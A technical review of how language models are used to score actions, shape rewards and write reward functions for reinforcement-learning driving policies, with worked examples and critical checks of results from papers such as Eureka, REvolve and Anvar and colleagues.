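# Language-model guidance for reinforcement learning in autonomous driving: methods, safety assurance and human-likeness

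## How a driving policy learns, and where a language model can enter

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. In autonomous driving, the program is a driving policy, a function that turns what the vehicle observes into an action such as braking or changing lane. Nearly all training takes place in simulation because mistakes can cause crashes.

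A policy of this kind can react quickly and consistently, but it learns only what its score measures, and engineers have found it very hard to express good driving as a number. Since 2023 researchers have added large language models, general models trained on text that read a description and write an answer, hoping to supply some of what the number leaves out. A hybrid controller is a driving system in which a language model guides a learned policy, in training or on the road. Its developers must also work out what evidence would show that it is safe, and whether driving like a human helps with that or distracts from it. Both questions depend on exactly where the language model is used in the learning process.

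### One lane change, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s in the middle lane of a highway. A lorry 30 m ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, and the left lane is free. *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making* (Pang, Wang and Li, 2024) formulates the lane-changing problem in a way typical of the field, which makes it useful for naming the problem's parts.

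The *state* is all the information the policy has at that moment. In Pang and colleagues' setup, it contains the position, speed and heading of the car and its neighbours, plus the distance to a target and the target's lane. Their *action* is one of five choices: change lane left, change lane right, carry on, speed up by 1 m/s, or slow down by 1 m/s. Coarse choices like these are called meta-actions, and a lower-level controller turns them into steering and acceleration. The *reward* is the number returned after each action. The simulator then advances the traffic by one step and produces a new state, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.

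Training aims at the sum of the rewards over the whole episode, the *return*, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a highway policy with γ = 0.98, so a reward thirty decisions away counts for about 55% as much as an immediate one. With a much lower γ, the policy would stay behind the lorry because the delayed benefit of overtaking would count for too little.

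A *value function*, V, estimates the return that the policy can still expect from a given state. Sitting behind the lorry has a lower value than cruising in the open left lane. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour from that state, and in its simplest form it is

A = r + γ·V(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current state is worth 18, the state after changing left 20, and the state after braking 17. Changing left brings a reward of 0.6, so with a discount factor of 0.98 its advantage is 0.6 + 0.98 × 20 − 18 = 2.2. Braking brings a reward of 0.7, but its advantage is 0.7 + 0.98 × 17 − 18 = −0.64. The lane change is the better move despite its lower immediate reward, so the training update makes it more likely next time.

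Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, went through about 100 studies and found that more than 80% used model-free methods, which learn straight from experience without first building a model of how traffic will move. Three algorithms come up again and again:

- **DQN** (deep Q-network) estimates the return of every available action and picks the highest, which suits a short menu such as the five meta-actions.
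- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) makes actions with a positive advantage more probable, and removes the incentive to shift any action's probability by more than 10 or 20% in one update.
- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) learns from stored experience and adds a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied, and it handles continuous steering and throttle.

### Why a hand-written reward goes wrong

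All of these algorithms are designed to maximize whatever reward they are given. Pang and colleagues use the sum of four terms. The first rewards completing the mission and penalizes failing it, the second rewards moving right and penalizes moving left, the third increases with speed, and the fourth penalizes closing in on the vehicle ahead. For the car behind the lorry, pulling out to the left lowers the second term and raises the third, so the correct decision depends on the weights. No traffic code supplies those weights, so someone has to choose them.

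*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts published reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and shows how they conflict. A penalty for hard braking makes the ride smoother but also discourages emergency stops. A flat penalty for collisions treats a slow bump the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. The worst case is a stationary obstacle that blocks the lane. If each second of waiting carries a small penalty, the total eventually exceeds the penalty for a crash, and driving into the obstacle becomes the best available action. Most of the papers in the review simply sum their terms. Weighting the terms helps, but the best weights change with the situation. A strict ranking, such as safety above comfort, needs no weights, but it requires hand-set thresholds and cannot treat two aims as equals.

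The difficulty shows up even in a simple reward. The default code for highway-env, the Farama Foundation's simplified traffic simulator, subtracts 1 point for a crash, adds up to 0.4 for speed between 20 and 30 m/s and up to 0.1 for keeping right, then rescales the total to run from 0 to 1. In the leftmost lane, a second at 20 m/s scores about 0.67 and a second at 30 m/s about 0.93. A car that holds 20 m/s for a full 40-second episode scores 26.7 points, while a car that holds 30 m/s for 29 seconds and crashes in the thirtieth scores slightly more, about 27. Discounting widens the gap. The rescaling prevents negative rewards, because with them a policy might do best by crashing early to stop the losses, as the developers explain on the Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page. On the same page, they call designing a reward that yields realistic driving a challenging problem and say they deliberately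 leave it unsolved.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of arithmetic into a test. For nine published reward functions they compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. They then worked out how often a policy could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would still have approved of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where nobody should expect road manners.)

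One argument for lenient penalties is that a beginner policy crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty would teach it, correctly, that the safest thing is never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but reject lenient penalties as the solution, because a designer can start from a decent policy or raise the collision weight in stages until it reaches its true value. They found that, in practice, all eight research teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looked satisfactory. Thirteen of the 19 papers they surveyed also used reward shaping, an extra signal that steers or speeds up learning, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre. Shaping can change which policy is best, although one form, potential-based shaping, has been proved not to.

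One response is to simplify the reward. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues showed that PPO failed to optimise a popular summed reward once they enlarged the batches of experience behind each update. They replaced the sum with a single term, the share of the route completed, and let infractions either end the episode or scale that share down. With 300 million samples, the resulting policy beat other reinforcement-learning methods by a large margin on a long-route benchmark. Any richer reward proposed by a language model has to beat this kind of baseline as well as weaker ones. The simpler reward still required a person to decide what counts as an infraction and how heavily to penalise each one.

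### Time to collision

Many of these rewards, and many reported safety results, use time to collision (TTC), which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. The car behind the lorry has a gap of 30 m and closes it at 25 − 20 = 5 m/s, so its TTC is 6 seconds, the time until they collide if neither driver changes speed or direction. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC to distance as a measure of risk because a small TTC requires an immediate response, whereas a small gap may be harmless.

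Time to collision (TTC) has a major weakness. It is infinite whenever the car behind is no faster than the one in front, however short the gap. Two cars travelling 15 m apart at 30 m/s are dangerously close, with only half a second between them, but their TTC is infinite. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower has not reacted after one second, the gap is 12 m, the closing speed is 6 m/s and the TTC is 2 seconds. TTC also does not account for how bad the impact would be, and in this form it does not detect a vehicle that is about to cut in from the next lane.

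Pang and colleagues apply their TTC penalty only when the gap is shorter than the distance the car covers in one second. At 25 m/s that distance is 25 m, so the lorry at 30 m triggers no penalty. If the lorry were 20 m away and the closing speed were the same, the TTC would be 4 seconds and the penalty would be a quarter of its weight.

### Two simulators, and what they leave out

Most experiments on hybrid controllers run in one of two simulators. The first, highway-env, models traffic as simple vehicles moving on a flat road map. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the default task has four lanes, 50 vehicles and one decision per second for 40 seconds. The policy normally chooses among meta-actions like the five above. Each choice sets a target lane or speed, and built-in controllers handle the steering and acceleration, according to the foundation's *Actions* page.

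The other cars follow two formulas, which the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives in full. The Intelligent Driver Model sets their acceleration:

acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d\*/d)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ the driver's preferred speed, δ an exponent that varies a little between drivers, d the actual gap, and d\* the driver's preferred gap, which grows with speed and with closing speed. With the default settings, a driver following at a steady 20 m/s prefers a gap of 40 m. A second formula, MOBIL, permits a lane change only if the new follower would not have to brake too hard and the change increases acceleration enough. Neither formula represents drivers who look at a phone, misjudge a gap or wave somebody in.

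*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a much richer simulator, built on a commercial game engine, with three-dimensional towns, pedestrians, traffic lights and weather. A policy can receive camera images, and it controls steering, throttle and brake directly. The paper's reinforcement-learning agent trained for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms: speed, progress to the goal, collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane. The original towns had 4.3 km of road in total. According to CARLA's documentation, the current release, version 1.0, also renders highways and rural roads and simulates lidar and radar.

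Better graphics do not make simulated road users behave more realistically. In the 2017 version of CARLA, cars used a basic controller that followed lanes, lights and speed limits. When a car hit a pedestrian, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and placed another elsewhere. Delavari and colleagues list limited variety of behaviour among the persistent problems of CARLA research, along with the difficulty of transferring policies to real roads.

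*PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) illustrates that second problem by feeding recorded images from a real car's front camera to an agent from CARLA. The agent steered left where the road turned left, but it barely used the throttle. Because the images were a recording, its commands did not move the car, so the result shows hesitation but not what would have happened in traffic. Agents also had trouble when moved between simulators. SimLingo, a driving agent built around a vision-language model, covered 130 m of its route in one scene in the MetaDrive simulator and none in one scene in AWSIM, another simulator. A success rate from highway-env or CARLA primarily describes performance in that simulator and gives only indirect evidence of performance on real roads.

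### What a language model adds

A language model learns from large amounts of text which words are likely to follow which, and so picks up a good deal about the world. A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text, so it can answer questions about a camera picture. The developer's program sends either model a *prompt*, the text that sets out the task. Anvar and colleagues wrote a prompt for highway driving that lists the car's speed and the TTC in the left, current and right lanes. It instructs the model to treat any TTC under 2 seconds as dangerous, to speed up only when the TTC in the current lane is more than 3 seconds, and to reply with a single digit for one of five actions. For the car behind the lorry, the prompt would list a TTC of 6.0 seconds in the current lane.

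The language model's answer may be a *hallucination*, which is a fluent answer that is false about the scene or the task. For example, the model may confidently report that the left lane is clear when the prompt gives that lane a TTC of 1 second. The wording of a hallucination does not distinguish it from a correct answer. Anvar and colleagues also point to inconsistent outputs and network delay. If an answer takes 2 seconds, a car at 25 m/s travels 50 m before receiving it, which closes a third of the gap to the lorry.

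Drawing on 98 applied studies, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Traffic Systems*, assign context and background knowledge to language models, and real-time control and safety verification to classical physics-based and optimisation methods. They regard this division as structural rather than as a gap that better engineering will close. That is a strong conclusion to draw from literature gathered in December 2025, given how fast the models change, but most hybrid controllers assume the same division.

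The language model should contribute *flexibility* and the driving policy *precision*. Flexibility means coping with unfamiliar situations and verbal instructions without retraining, such as a mattress in the road or a passenger who feels sick and asks for a gentler ride. Precision means consistently choosing correct actions with the accuracy and speed needed. Choosing the right type of model doesn't guarantee either quality. A policy that brakes within a hundredth of a second is still imprecise if it brakes for the wrong reason, and a language model that disregards half its prompt isn't usefully flexible.

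### Six places to enter

Researchers have connected language models to the learning process at six main points.

| Entry point | What the language model supplies | What happens to it | Is the language model still present on the road? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring actions | A rating of an action the policy has just tried | It becomes part of the reward | No |
| Writing reward code | A program that computes the reward | The policy trains on that reward | No |
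| Judging images | A VLM's assessment of a camera view, for example how dangerous it looks | It becomes part of the reward | No, if the assessment feeds only the reward |
| Suggesting actions | The action it would take in the current state | The policy learns from it, or the simulator carries it out in place of the policy's own choice | No |
| Supplying hints | A description or assessment of the scene | The policy weighs it alongside its other inputs | Yes, if the trained policy expects the hint as an input; no, if hints serve only in training |
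| Commanding at runtime | A goal, a meta-action or a driving style | The policy or a lower controller carries it out | Yes |

The last column matters most for safety. When the language model is used only in training, a slow answer delays only the training, which is why Anvar and colleagues kept theirs out of the deployed car. Its mistakes can still affect how the car drives. A false score or a bad suggestion, repeated often enough in training, becomes part of the policy, where an engineer can no longer read it as text and object to it. Such a car also cannot take a spoken request, because nothing on board understands language. A language model that commands the policy at runtime keeps that ability, but its delays and hallucinations then occur in live traffic, and a bad command is carried out unless it is stopped by the policy or by a safety filter that checks each proposed action.

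## A language model that scores each driving action

The most direct way to use a language model in training is to ask it after every action whether the action was good, and include its answer in the reward. The developer then only has to describe good driving in a prompt of a few sentences. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this early on with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models*. They took the idea from experiments in which a language model supplied the reward for negotiation tasks and the Ultimatum Game, a bargaining exercise.

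GPT-3.5 scored actions indirectly. At each step, a program gave it a written description of the scene, including nearby vehicles, the car's last action and a ready-made assessment of whether each lane change was safe. GPT-3.5 then named one of the five meta-actions. The driving policy, a DQN, received 1 point if it had chosen the same action and 0 otherwise, even if its choice was equally sensible. Zhou and colleagues added this point to weighted terms for safety and efficiency and rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. The policy's choices eventually matched GPT-3.5's about half the time.

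Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy drove more like a human, but they did not compare it with any human driving. They wrote one prompt for an "aggressive" driver and one for a "conservative" driver, then counted how often each resulting policy sped up or changed lane. The aggressive policy sped up in 84% of its actions and the conservative one in under 1%, against 42% for a plain DQN, so the wording of a prompt can change how the trained policy drives. However, the aggressive policy changed lane in only 2% of its actions, against 31% for the plain DQN, which is not what one would expect of an aggressive driver.

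The safety gain also did not appear when Zhou and colleagues removed reward terms one at a time. A policy trained on safety and efficiency alone had a collision score of −0.12, where 0 is best. Adding GPT-3.5's point left that score unchanged and raised the speed score from 0.55 to 0.75.

### A mark out of ten

Anvar and colleagues' November 2025 test was more informative because it compared the hybrid with each of its two components alone. They ran two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, on a single consumer graphics card. Both are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how a stronger scorer would perform.

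The driving policy was again a DQN. Its inputs were four numbers: the car's speed and the TTC in the left, current and right lanes. After each action, a program sent the language model the action's name and the car's speed and current-lane TTC before and after it. The prompt instructed the model to mark the action from 0 to 10, putting collision avoidance first but also valuing smooth, human-like driving and, where safe, a speed of about 30 m/s. Dividing the mark by ten gives a score *s* between 0 and 1, the same range as the simulator's reward *R*.

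The language model scores each action with less information than the policy has. Its prompt omits the time to collision (TTC) for both side lanes, even when the action is a lane change. For example, if a car behind a lorry moves left and cuts in front of a van, the TTC ahead rises and the speed stays the same, so the manoeuvre looks like a good overtake in the prompt. If the car stays behind the lorry instead, the model must score that decision without information about whether the left lane was free.

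Anvar and colleagues combined *R* and *s* in three ways, which they call dense, averaged and centred. They trained every policy in highway-fast, a lighter version of the highway task with three lanes and 30-second episodes, and tested each for 100 episodes there, on the standard highway and in a merging task. Success means finishing the episode without a collision. These are the results after 50,000 training steps, with the published speed scores converted to metres per second:

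| Controller | Success, highway | Success, highway-fast | Success, merge | Mean speed, highway | Lane changes per highway episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 89% | 79% | 73% | 26.8 m/s | 4.47 |
| Qwen alone | 87% | 72% | 31% | 22.3 m/s | 0.06 |
| Gemma alone | 91% | 94% | 75% | 20.7 m/s | 0 |
| Hybrid, Qwen, dense | 91% | 89% | 90% | 23.2 m/s | 2.07 |
| Hybrid, Qwen, averaged | 57% | 57% | 54% | 27.8 m/s | 7.83 |
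| Hybrid, Qwen, centred | 80% | 79% | 74% | 27.0 m/s | 8.22 |
| Hybrid, Gemma, dense | 95% | 91% | 91% | 22.3 m/s | 2.45 |
| Hybrid, Gemma, averaged | 99% | 96% | 98% | 22.6 m/s | 1.15 |
| Hybrid, Gemma, centred | 97% | 96% | 97% | 22.2 m/s | 0.68 |

According to the abstract, the hybrids "consistently fall between these extremes", meaning between the policy alone and the language model alone. This is roughly right for speed, where 13 of the 18 hybrid results after 50,000 steps fall between the two. For success, only 3 do, while 12 are better than both and 3 are worse than both.

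The method's worst case is the averaged Qwen hybrid on the highway, which crashed in 43 of 100 episodes, while the policy alone crashed in 11 and Qwen alone in 13. Its best case is Gemma in the merging task, where the hybrids succeeded in 91 to 98% of episodes and neither the policy nor Gemma alone exceeded 75%. Those hybrids drove more slowly, averaging between 23 and 24 m/s, compared with 27.4 m/s for the policy alone.

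### Three formulas, one reward

The table appears to show that the way of combining the two signals matters a great deal. Written out, the three schemes are:

- Dense: R + s
- Averaged: 0.5·R + 0.5·s, which is (R + s)/2
- Centred: R + (s − 0.5), rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Before rescaling, the centred total ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Adding 0.5 and dividing by 2 rescales it to between 0 and 1 and gives (R + s)/2. The averaged and centred schemes therefore produce the same reward at every step, and the dense scheme produces twice that. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, treat this kind of rescaling as already familiar from utility theory.

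Under the three schemes, Qwen's hybrids succeeded in 91%, 57% and 80% of highway episodes and in 90%, 54% and 74% of merging episodes. The best and worst schemes differed by more than 30 percentage points in both settings, even though all three were versions of one reward.

The size of the reward can affect training even when it does not change the best policy. A DQN corrects its estimates in proportion to their errors, at least up to a point, and larger rewards produce larger errors. This might explain some of the gap between the dense and averaged rewards, but not the 23-point gap on the highway between the averaged and centred rewards, which are identical according to the printed formulas. Either the code departed from those formulas, or two runs of the same experiment can end 23 points apart. Anvar and colleagues do not link to any code, so an outsider cannot tell which.

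They report a single random seed, 42, for training. Repeating an experiment with the same seed should give similar results, but a language model can return different scores for the same prompt, and a few different scores early in training can lead to a different policy. The three low figures for the averaged Qwen hybrid also aren't independent evidence, because they come from one policy, trained once and tested in three places.

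If the printed formulas are correct, the experiment is more useful as an accidental repeat than as a comparison of schemes. Each language model has six hybrids, from three schemes at two training lengths (20,000 and 50,000 steps). Gemma's six succeeded in 94 to 100% of highway episodes, and all drove more slowly than the policy alone. Qwen's six succeeded in 57 to 96%. The Gemma hybrids' caution therefore seems to be a stable result, but the ranking of the three schemes appears to be due to chance.

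### What a hundred episodes can show

Anvar and colleagues point to the dense Gemma hybrid's 95% on the highway, against 89% for the policy alone, as evidence that the extra signal guides the policy towards safer behaviour. In counts, that is 5 crashes against 11. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.89 × 0.11/100) ≈ 0.038

so the 95% interval for the six-point gain runs from about −1.5 to +13.5 points. The hybrid may be a good deal safer, or very slightly worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, each policy would need about 320 test episodes. Both policies did face the same hundred random starts, and an episode-by-episode comparison could narrow the interval, but the published figures are totals.

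After 20,000 steps, the averaged Gemma hybrid finished all 100 highway episodes without a crash, but 100 episodes are too few to show that crashes are rare. A policy that crashes in 3% of episodes would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. At the default episode length of 40 seconds, a 3% crash rate means about one crash every 22 minutes of driving.

Chance in the test episodes cannot explain the gap between 57% and 89%, however. The gap is 32 points, give or take 12, so the two policies do differ. The difference could come from the language model or from chance variation between training runs, and only more training runs can show which. Chennaka and Nidamanuri (2026), in *Trust-Guided Multimodal LLM Integration with Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, went some way towards this by using three seeds. They ran 2,250 episodes across ten scenarios and 15 configurations,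 which is 50 episodes for each configuration and seed if spread evenly. They also trained a gate that estimates from the sensor readings how far to trust the language model's output. They report 47.8% fewer collisions with language-model reward shaping.

### Where the caution comes from

Language models appear to be somewhat cautious on their own. When Anvar and colleagues let Qwen and Gemma choose the actions directly, with no reward, both drove slowly and almost never changed lane, although they were prompted to drive at about 30 m/s where safe. In one test, the car was travelling at 22 m/s, and the time to collision was 1 second in the left and current lanes and 4 seconds in the right lane. Under the prompt's rules, the models should have preferred the safest lane, but both chose to slow down.

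The simulator then makes slow driving look safer than it is. Anvar and colleagues noticed that other traffic ends up well ahead of a slow car, so the slow car has little to hit, and the simulator's code shows why. The program creates the learning car first, at 25 m/s. According to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, it then places each new vehicle ahead of the furthest one already on the road, at 70 to 80% of the speed limit, or 21 to 24 m/s. The other cars keep their starting speed as their target, while the learning car chooses between 20, 25 and 30 m/s, according to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*.

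In the simulator, a car that drops to 20 m/s is slower than all the traffic ahead of it, unless a queue forms, and it starts with no traffic behind. On a real motorway, lorries would be closing in from behind. Gemma alone averaged about 20.5 m/s in highway-fast and succeeded in 94% of episodes, but it is hard to say how much of that success came from its judgment. A policy that always chooses "slow down" would show how safe a car can be in this simulator just by driving slowly, but Anvar and colleagues do not report one.

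The reward formula can also produce caution, even if the language model has no opinion at all. Take a driver who earns a reward r at every step and has a probability p of crashing, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.98, the value of driving on is this step's reward plus the discounted value of surviving to the next step:

V = r + 0.98·(1 − p)·V, so V = r / (1 − 0.98·(1 − p))

In a made-up example, fast driving earns a reward of 1 per step with a 2% risk of crashing, while slow driving earns 0.6 with a 0.5% risk. The language model scores both 8 out of 10 at every step.

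| | Reward per step | Crash risk per step | Value without the mark | Value with 0.8 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 2% | 25.3 | 45.5 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0.5% | 24.1 | 56.2 |

Fast driving earns slightly more total reward than slow driving before the language model's marks are added. Adding them puts slow driving well ahead, even though the model never marked it higher than fast driving. The mark acts as a reward for still being on the road, and the slow driver receives it for longer. In this example, any constant mark above about 0.8 out of 10 is enough to put slow driving ahead.

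The effect depends on how the learner treats the time limit. If it treats 30 seconds as the end of the drive, fast driving still scores higher, 31.9 to 29.8. The full effect occurs when the learner treats the limit as an interruption and keeps estimating what would have come next.

The centred scheme might have reduced this reward, since it subtracts 0.5 from every score, but rescaling the total to the range from 0 to 1 adds the 0.5 back. The Farama Foundation makes a related mistake on its page about rewards, where it says that shifting all rewards up or down doesn't affect the best policy. In any task that a crash cuts short, such a shift changes the value of surviving, so it can change the best policy. The claim also conflicts with the Foundation's own reason for ruling out negative rewards.

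It is unclear how much of the observed caution comes from this reward. The reward could explain why the Gemma hybrids and the dense Qwen hybrids all drove slowly. It doesn't explain the averaged Qwen hybrids well, since after 50,000 steps they drove faster than the policy alone and crashed far more often. A simple test would be to replace every score with the average score and train again. If the policy still slows down, the language model's judgments were not the cause.

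### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

There is a way to add a language model's opinion without paying for survival. Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can add any bonus of the form

F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

and leave the best policy unchanged. Φ, the *potential*, can be any function that gives each state a number. The bonus pays for moving to a better-rated state and charges for moving to a worse one.

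Suppose the language model rates being stuck behind the lorry at 0.4 and being in the open left lane at 0.9. With γ = 0.98, pulling out earns a shaping reward of 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.482, and going back behind the lorry earns 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.508. With the second reward discounted by one step, the round trip totals −0.016, so weaving in and out gains nothing. If the model instead scored each move 8 out of 10, and each score were added directly to the reward as 0.8, the same round trip would earn 1.58 after discounting. Klassen (2016) recounts the classic failure of this kind in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, where a simulated cyclist rode in circles to collect its shaping reward.

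The proof relies on cancellation. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole drive, only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every policy. No policy can therefore raise the discounted sum of the added rewards by looping, although individual steps around a loop can still carry a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the task. Anvar and colleagues' scores and Zhou and colleagues' point for agreement are both of that other kind.

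*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode. In driving, a crash is such a state. Suppose a language model rates every state at 5, including crashes, and the discount factor is 0.98. Each step then adds 0.98 × 5 − 5 = −0.1 to the reward. The discounted total is −5 for driving on forever but only −0.1 for crashing at once, which encourages the agent to crash. If the crash has a potential of zero, the crashing step adds −5 instead, and the two totals are equal.

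*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to language models. The model rates how close an agent is to completing its current subgoal, from 0 to 1, and this rating is used as the potential. In a three-state example with potentials deliberately set up to 20 times as large as the real reward, the best policy stayed the same.

Their general proof has a gap, though. The printed formula uses the old subgoal in both terms, so the cancellation fails whenever the subgoal changes, and the agent keeps part of the bonus. Using the new subgoal in the first term would fix this. The cancellation also requires a state to have the same rating when the car arrives and when it leaves, so a program should store each rating instead of asking the language model for it twice.

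The theorem does not establish whether such a bonus helps, and a poor potential can slow learning badly. Hounwanou and colleagues did not test theirs in training because two model calls per step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Instead, they ran a small grid-world trial with the bonus switched off, using the language model only to supply subgoals. The hybrid reached the goal in 9% of episodes, compared with 28% for plain PPO, but each was run with three seeds and the intervals overlapped. The subgoals never advanced because the model's wording did not match the phrases the program checked for.

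A more basic difficulty for driving is that the theorem guarantees the same best policy as the designer's original reward *R*, even if *R* is wrong. If *R* penalizes crashes too lightly, a potential-based bonus will at best help the policy learn the wrong trade-off sooner. Developers who use a language model because they distrust their reward need its scores to change which policy is best, but then errors in those scores can also change which policy is best.

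## A language model that writes the reward function

A language model can write a short program that computes the reward from quantities such as speed, lane position and collisions, instead of scoring every action itself. The program gives engineers an explicit rule to read before training starts, which thousands of separate scores would not, and the simulator can run it at every step without calling the language model again. However, nobody can reliably tell from the code how a policy trained on it will drive, so researchers have the language model write many candidate programs, train a policy on each and keep the ones that work.

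### The loop

Most of these systems follow a procedure that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, developed for simulated robots:

1. The developer gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that name the available variables.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Each returns a total and, separately, the value of every term in it.
3. A program trains a policy on each function that runs without errors, and grades the policy on a success measure that the developer supplied in advance.
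4. The program sends the best function back to GPT-4 with a record of how each term changed during training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of that function, and the cycle repeats, for five rounds in all.

The record in step 4 matters because a success measure alone does not show what to change. If one term stayed flat throughout training, the policy could not learn from it, and GPT-4 can rescale or rewrite it. When Ma, Liang and colleagues withheld the term-by-term record, the average score on one of their two groups of tasks fell by 28.6%.

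Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 robot tasks. The comparison somewhat favored Eureka, because it ran five searches of up to 80 candidates each for every task and chose the winners using the same measure as the final comparison, while the experts provided one finished function per task.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*, applied the loop to highway-env, with a DQN as the driving policy. They report a success rate 22% higher than with an expert's hand-written reward. A car succeeds if it makes 40 decisions without a collision, at any speed, and slow cars can easily avoid collisions in this simulator. Their published revised reward function gives about 80% of its maximum for driving slowly in the right-hand lane without crashing, compared with about 73% for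 the simulator's default reward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more cautious driving.

The same group followed this with AutoReward, also in 2024. Its title includes the phrase "closed-loop reward design", but *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the systems that rely heavily on a person's feedback about each trained agent. AutoReward later served as a baseline for a system that gives the policy hints. In *LearningFlow* (2025), several language-model agents share the work of writing the rewards and the sequence of training scenarios for urban driving.

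### Breeding reward functions

Eureka needs a success measure to start, and good driving is hard to measure for the same reasons that it is hard to reward. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) uses human judgment in place of that measure. Eureka also revises only the current best reward function, whereas *REvolve* imitates biological evolution more fully by keeping a population of reward functions from one generation to the next.

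The language model produces new functions by *mutation*, which changes a single term of one parent function, or by *crossover*, which combines terms from two parents, for example the speed term of one and the steering term of the other. The population is divided into *islands*, subgroups that evolve separately, so that one early success does not displace every other approach.

In one published mutation, the language model rewrote the steering term of the reward function in response to raters' feedback. The raters had approved of the car's collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and turns but disliked its steering. The original term was exp(−T·s/0.1), where s is the spread of recent steering commands and T sets how sharply the bonus falls. The language model squared the ratio, giving exp(−T·(s/0.1)²). With T = 1, a small spread of 0.05 now earns 0.78 instead of 0.61, and a large spread of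 0.2 earns 0.02 instead of 0.14. The car therefore loses less of the bonus for minor corrections and more for swerving, which is a sensible response to the complaint.

Hazra and colleagues ran the experiments in AirSim, a Microsoft simulator with realistic three-dimensional scenes. They ran two searches with different random seeds, each lasting seven generations with 16 policies per generation. In every generation, ten raters each watched 20 pairs of video clips and chose the better driver in each pair. This gave 200 comparisons per generation, and each policy appeared in 25 of them on average.

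An Elo rating, the system that chess federations use, turned those choices into a ranking. In its usual form, a policy with rating R_A should beat one with rating R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. Elo ratings are purely relative. If all 16 policies in a generation run red lights, one of them still comes top.

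The raters judged safety and naturalness together. They chose a clip and ticked boxes for what the car did well or badly, including collision avoidance and smooth steering. The ticks give the language model specific feedback, but a single vote decides which reward functions survive. A policy can win that vote by driving more smoothly than the other, even if the other keeps a safer distance.

Hazra and colleagues conclude that REvolve's policies beat policies trained on an expert's reward or on Eureka's rewards, and come close to a human driver. On their driving score, the best reward function from the search with raters reached 0.84. An automatic version, which used a computed score instead of raters, reached 0.81. Each figure comes from only two searches, so a gap this small can't be credited to the raters.

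The score is also somewhat suspect, because staying on the road until the end of an episode can't count for much of it. In denser traffic, REvolve's car lasted only 135 of the 1,000 steps in an episode, yet it scored 0.68, against 0.75 for the human driver.

### What the winning function rewards

Hazra and colleagues published the function that scored 0.84, so anyone can check what it asks for. Shortened and with simpler names, it is:

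```python
if collision:
    total = -100
elif speed < 4.5:
    total = -10
else:
    total = (speed_term                       # 1.5 to 1.8 at 9.0-10.5 m/s, else 0.24
             + 1.0 * exp(-offset / 0.1)       # closeness to the centre
             + 0.5 * exp(-wobble / 0.1))      # steady steering
return clip(total, -1, 1)
```

Most of the reward function looks reasonable. The penalty for a crash is ten times the penalty for driving too slowly, and the car gets more reward for keeping to its speed range, staying central and steering smoothly. The last line undoes nearly all of this, because `clip` turns any total above 1 into 1 and any total below −1 into −1.

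| Behaviour | Total before clipping | Reward the policy receives |
|---|---|---|
| 9.75 m/s, central, steady steering | 3.26 | 1 |
| 9.75 m/s, 1 m off centre, swerving | 1.79 | 1 |
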